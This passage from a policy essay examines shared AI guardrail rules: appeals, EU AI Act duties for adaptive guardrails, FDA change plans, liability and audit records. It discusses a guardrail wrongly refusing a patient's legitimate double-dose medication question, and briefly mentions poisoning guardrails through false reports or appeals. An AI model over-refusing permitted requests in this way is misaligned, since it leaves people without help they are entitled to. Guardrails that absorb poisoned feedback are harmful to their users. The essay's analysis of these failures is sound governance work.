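Samantha Lai and Yoel Roth are more worried that federated networks have too little protection. Their *Online Safety and the “Great Decentralization”* argues that these networks aren't equipped to deal with harassment, spam and coordinated manipulation, and that weaknesses on one server affect others. Their earlier paper, *Securing Federated Platforms* (2024), recommends shared responses to the most serious harms, along with open-source tools and transparent governance. These recommendations are compatible with shared lists, but someone has to maintain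 them. IFTAS closed most of its services in 2025 after running short of money, which suggests that volunteers can't count on anyone to keep correcting a list.

### What carries over to guardrails

A shared guardrail can copy one contributor's mistake to every subscriber, as shared moderation lists do. Small operators will feel the same pressure to accept the default because they have fewer people to review it. If SAFE starts publishing detection rules, many companies will probably install them unchanged, even if SAFE only recommends them. SAFE's draft principles don't include a way for people affected by a rule to appeal.

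A bad guardrail rule can do far more damage than a bad fingerprint. If GIFCT's database wrongly includes a news video, the mistake affects people who post that video or a close copy. If a guard model learns to treat any mention of a terrorist group as praise, it may block every news story about the group, including future ones. Blocking a server falls somewhere in between, since it affects future posts but only those from that server.

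Fingerprints are also easier to correct than written rules. A service can search its records for every file that matched a bad hash and restore it. With a written rule, the operator has to judge each blocked message again, and two guard models may disagree about the same message. A successful appeal at one company may therefore reveal a fault in that company's model rather than in the shared rule.

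One practical way to handle appeals like those over the Colombian cartoon would be to give each shared rule a public identifier, which operators would include when they tell someone that the rule blocked their message. When a human reviewer at one company upheld an appeal, the company would send the library the identifier, the policy version and the name of the guard model, but not the message. After perhaps ten successful appeals across all subscribers, the library would have to review the rule. At that threshold, the cartoon would have been reviewed long before the 215th appeal.

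The library would also need to tell every subscriber its decision, and subscribers' software would need to apply removals as reliably as additions. A blocked user would still appeal to the service they were using, but wouldn't have to repeat the appeal to the others.

An attacker might file false appeals to get a useful rule removed. Counting only appeals that a person has upheld would make this harder. During a review, operators could switch a spam rule to shadow mode, but they should probably keep enforcing a rule that blocks instructions for a nerve agent.

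## Legal responsibility for a guardrail that changes after release

A public identifier on each shared rule would help a user trace a mistaken block, but it wouldn't establish who is legally responsible for the mistake. The European Union's AI Act has rules for AI systems that change after release. Its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's risk class depends mainly on what it is for.

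### When a guardrail counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

A guardrail inside a high-risk system is subject to the same legal duties as the rest of that system. If a hiring tool uses a guard model to filter CVs before ranking them, a change to the guard model is a change to the hiring tool. These duties would not normally apply to the same guard model in a shop's chatbot.

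A guardrail can also itself be a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A guardrail that stops a medical device from recommending a dangerous dose seems to meet this definition, but one that only keeps the device's chatbot polite doesn't, unless its failure would endanger someone.

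A chatbot's legal classification can depend on how its seller describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot presented as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk if its maker doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

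The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
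| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The articles on reassessment and on monitoring after sale are outside the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they probably cannot be applied until the classification rules take effect.

A high-risk system put on the market before the new duties start to apply to it doesn't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include a significant change in design. Learning a rule through a mechanism present from the start probably doesn't count as one, but replacing the mechanism might. A provider could therefore gain a lot by releasing an adaptive guardrail shortly before the duties start to apply.

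### A duty to correct safeguards

The bans that start in December 2026 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They cover systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images without major technical changes, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The European Parliament and Council list prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards.

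A provider that learns of a way around its guardrail therefore can't leave the guardrail as it was. The Act doesn't require automatic learning, because a person could make the correction by hand. The correction must be reasonable for the type of release. A company can update an image generator it runs itself for every user, but it can't update copies of an open model on other people's computers.

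### Which changes require a new assessment

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A guardrail's operator may be a provider or a deployer.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before releasing it. Article 3 defines a later change as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

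CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, proposes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that official guidance cover changes to safeguards, such as reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. Such changes wouldn't always be substantial. Blocking one more spam phrase in a hiring tool probably wouldn't be, but adding a rule that removed CVs mentioning a disability clearly could be.

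Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

It is unclear how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. A strict reading would require the provider to describe each change, which would rule out most learned rules. A looser reading would let the provider describe how the guardrail changes and set limits. For example, the provider might declare that the guardrail can add rules about prescription medicines, and that each rule may block no more than 3 of 3,000 legitimate test questions.

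CERRE seems closer to the looser reading, since it accepts learning from user feedback if the provider anticipated it and the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The looser reading is more sensible because the exemption would rarely apply under the strict one. But a provider shouldn't rely completely on the looser reading before the Commission issues guidance.

Limiting each change isn't enough, because small increases in the false positive rate can add up, as they can with CAITLYN's rules. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. A provider could also limit the total increase in the false positive rate.

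An update to one system can cause problems in another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first system's scores. A planned update improves the scores for elderly patients, but the alarms become less reliable because their maker tested them with the old scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet patients may be less safe. A guardrail update could cause a similar problem by changing which messages reach a system that assesses symptoms.

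### Change plans for medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get some changes approved in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current terms. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), which covers an earlier version, the FDA authorises these changes as part of the initial application, and the maker can make them without submitting another.

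The maker must describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The table applies these requirements to a hypothetical guardrail in a medical device that advises patients on their medicines.

| Part of the plan | A change that could fit | A change that probably couldn't |
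|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Move the cut-off for blocking dose questions, within stated limits | Block a subject that nobody had considered |
| Method | Test each new cut-off on 3,000 questions labelled by pharmacists | Install any rule that arrives from an outside library |
| Effects | Estimate how many legitimate questions each cut-off would block | None known, because the rule comes from a different kind of service |

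The method in Sangfor's pipeline is precise enough to write down, and staff confirm each threat before training starts. A plan might cover training the guard on new disguises for a harm it already blocks, since the policy stays the same. But adding a new category of harm changes the policy, so a medical device maker would probably need a new authorisation.

The FDA examines a plan before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool would normally judge its own plan, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside bodies assess. Medical devices, however, often need an outside assessment in the EU. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says that these assessments traditionally tested whether a device gave the same result under the same conditions, which a device that keeps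 learning may not do.

### Feedback loops, poisoning and monitoring

Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems that learn so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Suppose a hiring chatbot's guardrail often blocks applicants who write in a dialect. Many give up, so the guardrail gets few examples of legitimate messages in that dialect and keeps blocking them.

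Selective complaints could make LiSA drift towards leniency, which also seems to fit this description. A provider of a high-risk system would therefore have a legal reason to check random samples of allowed requests as well as read complaints.

High-risk systems must also resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter how they work. Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the weaknesses that providers should address where appropriate. The word "unauthorised" fits someone who breaks into a rule library better than someone who files false reports, because a user who clicks "report a mistake" has permission to do so. It's debatable whether lying in the report makes that user unauthorised. Five colleagues who report the same honest misunderstanding aren't attackers, but the provider would still have to deal with their reports, because the Act's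 accuracy requirement doesn't depend on motives.

The Omnibus lets some providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but it doesn't remove the duty to deal with feedback loops.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release by collecting and reviewing experience from its use to find out whether anything needs correcting. A rise in wrongly blocked questions belongs in this review. It will rarely count as a "serious incident", which the provider must report to the authorities, because the definition covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

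### A blocked question at a clinic

Suppose a company runs a chat app for teenagers. Its guardrail learns to block questions about taking a double dose of medicine, based on reports it receives. A nonprofit adds the rule to its free, open library. A guardrail vendor installs the rule for all its customers, including a clinic with a patient chatbot. A woman who missed her morning tablet asks the chatbot whether she should take two in the evening, and it refuses to answer.

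If the clinic offers the chatbot only for appointments and opening hours, it probably isn't high-risk, and the patient would have to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence law. If the chatbot is meant to advise on medicines, it may be a medical device and fall under the high-risk duties from August 2028. The table assumes that those duties apply.

| Party | Likely position under the AI Act | What is unclear |
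|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Deployer if it bought a finished medical chatbot; provider if it built one or gave a general chatbot this purpose | Whether accepting automatic updates makes it responsible for them |
| Guardrail vendor | Supplier of a component | Whether installing the rule makes it the provider of the whole chatbot |
| Nonprofit | Probably no duties for an open library of written rules | Whether anyone has to tell it that the rule failed |
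| Contributor | Probably no duties towards the clinic | Whether it is liable for a careless contribution |

Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. If the new rule went beyond what the original assessment allowed, the vendor might become responsible for a medical chatbot it had never seen. The vendor could reply that the clinic made the change by leaving automatic updates on. The Act doesn't clearly settle this, and the Commission is still preparing guidance on Article 25.

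When a new provider takes over, the original provider must help it. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the company that modifies a system to tell the original provider about the change.

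The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs from them. Both sides can now be fined for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, which would probably protect the nonprofit. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so the nonprofit might have less protection if it distributed a guard model built on one than if it distributed only written rules.

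Fines don't compensate the patient, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help her if she guesses wrongly and becomes ill. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She could claim against the chatbot's manufacturer, and perhaps against the vendor as the maker of a defective component, but she would have to link her illness to a defect. She couldn't claim for a refusal that only wasted her time. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the nonprofit would probably be exempt from this law too.

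It seems fairest to hold the vendor primarily responsible for the rule, because the vendor chose to install it, earns money from the guardrail and can withdraw the rule from every customer at once. The clinic knows its patients better, so it should test the guardrail on the questions they ask and give them another way to get an answer. The contract can set out these responsibilities, and it should also require the vendor to identify the source of each imported rule and let the clinic switch off any such rule.

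### What an annual audit can establish

Some American states are looking to outside auditors. Illinois passed an AI audit law in 2026, and California legislators have pursued a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help people identify auditors, but it doesn't determine what they should test.

A guardrail that changes every day has 365 versions in a year. An auditor who tests only the current one learns little about the others. Testing a random 20 would help, but the sample would have only about a one in three chance of including a bad rule that was active for one week. An annual audit is better at checking the process, such as who can approve a rule, whether the company tested rules first and how quickly it removed those that failed.

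To judge a particular past decision, the auditor needs records that let someone restore the guardrail as it was at that moment.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time, verdict and confidence score | Confirm what the guardrail did |
| Versions of the guard model, policy and cut-off | Restore the same guardrail |
| Rules consulted for this case | See which lessons could have affected the verdict |
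| Source of each rule, its evidence and its approver | Find out who introduced the mistake and why it passed |
| The user's message and the earlier conversation | Run the case again |

LiSA rebuilds much of its memory from past reports, so its operator would also need to keep a dated copy of the whole memory. With these records, an auditor could run the clinic patient's question 20 times with the double-dose rule and 20 times without it. If the guardrail blocks the question 19 times with the rule and never without it, the rule almost certainly caused the refusal. A single rerun would be weaker evidence because language models can give different answers to the same input.

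The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and it requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an annual audit, because an auditor who arrives in December may find nothing from before June. The Commission's AI Office can order some companies to retain data and explain their systems, but an order can't recover records they have already deleted. These companies include those that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

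### Limits on keeping conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires, so they can't keep every conversation indefinitely. A clinic that collects a message to answer it also needs a legal basis for using it to train a guardrail. Messages about illness get extra protection as health data.

The Omnibus leaves the GDPR in force but allows a narrow use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. For example, a clinic could examine health data to check whether its guardrail blocks disabled patients more often than others, but only if this was strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. It couldn't pass the data to anyone else and would have to delete it after correcting the bias. The permission doesn't cover improving a guardrail's ability to catch jailbreaks or sending patients'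 messages to a shared library.

Deleting a message doesn't delete what the guardrail learned from it. A written rule may repeat personal details, as with LiSA's rules about a man called Ben. An operator can search written rules for names and remove them, but can't do the same with a guard model's weights. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. Those guidelines could usefully cover what a guardrail retains from deleted messages.

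An operator can keep two separate logs. One would record each change to the guardrail, with its source, tests and approvals but no conversations, and the operator could keep it for years. The other would hold the conversations, which the operator would delete after a short period unless a user had appealed. The operator could also offer a blocked user a copy of the conversation and keep only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. If the user complained a year later, she could supply her copy and an auditor could check it against the hash. The hash might still count as personal data, but it would reveal much less than the conversation.
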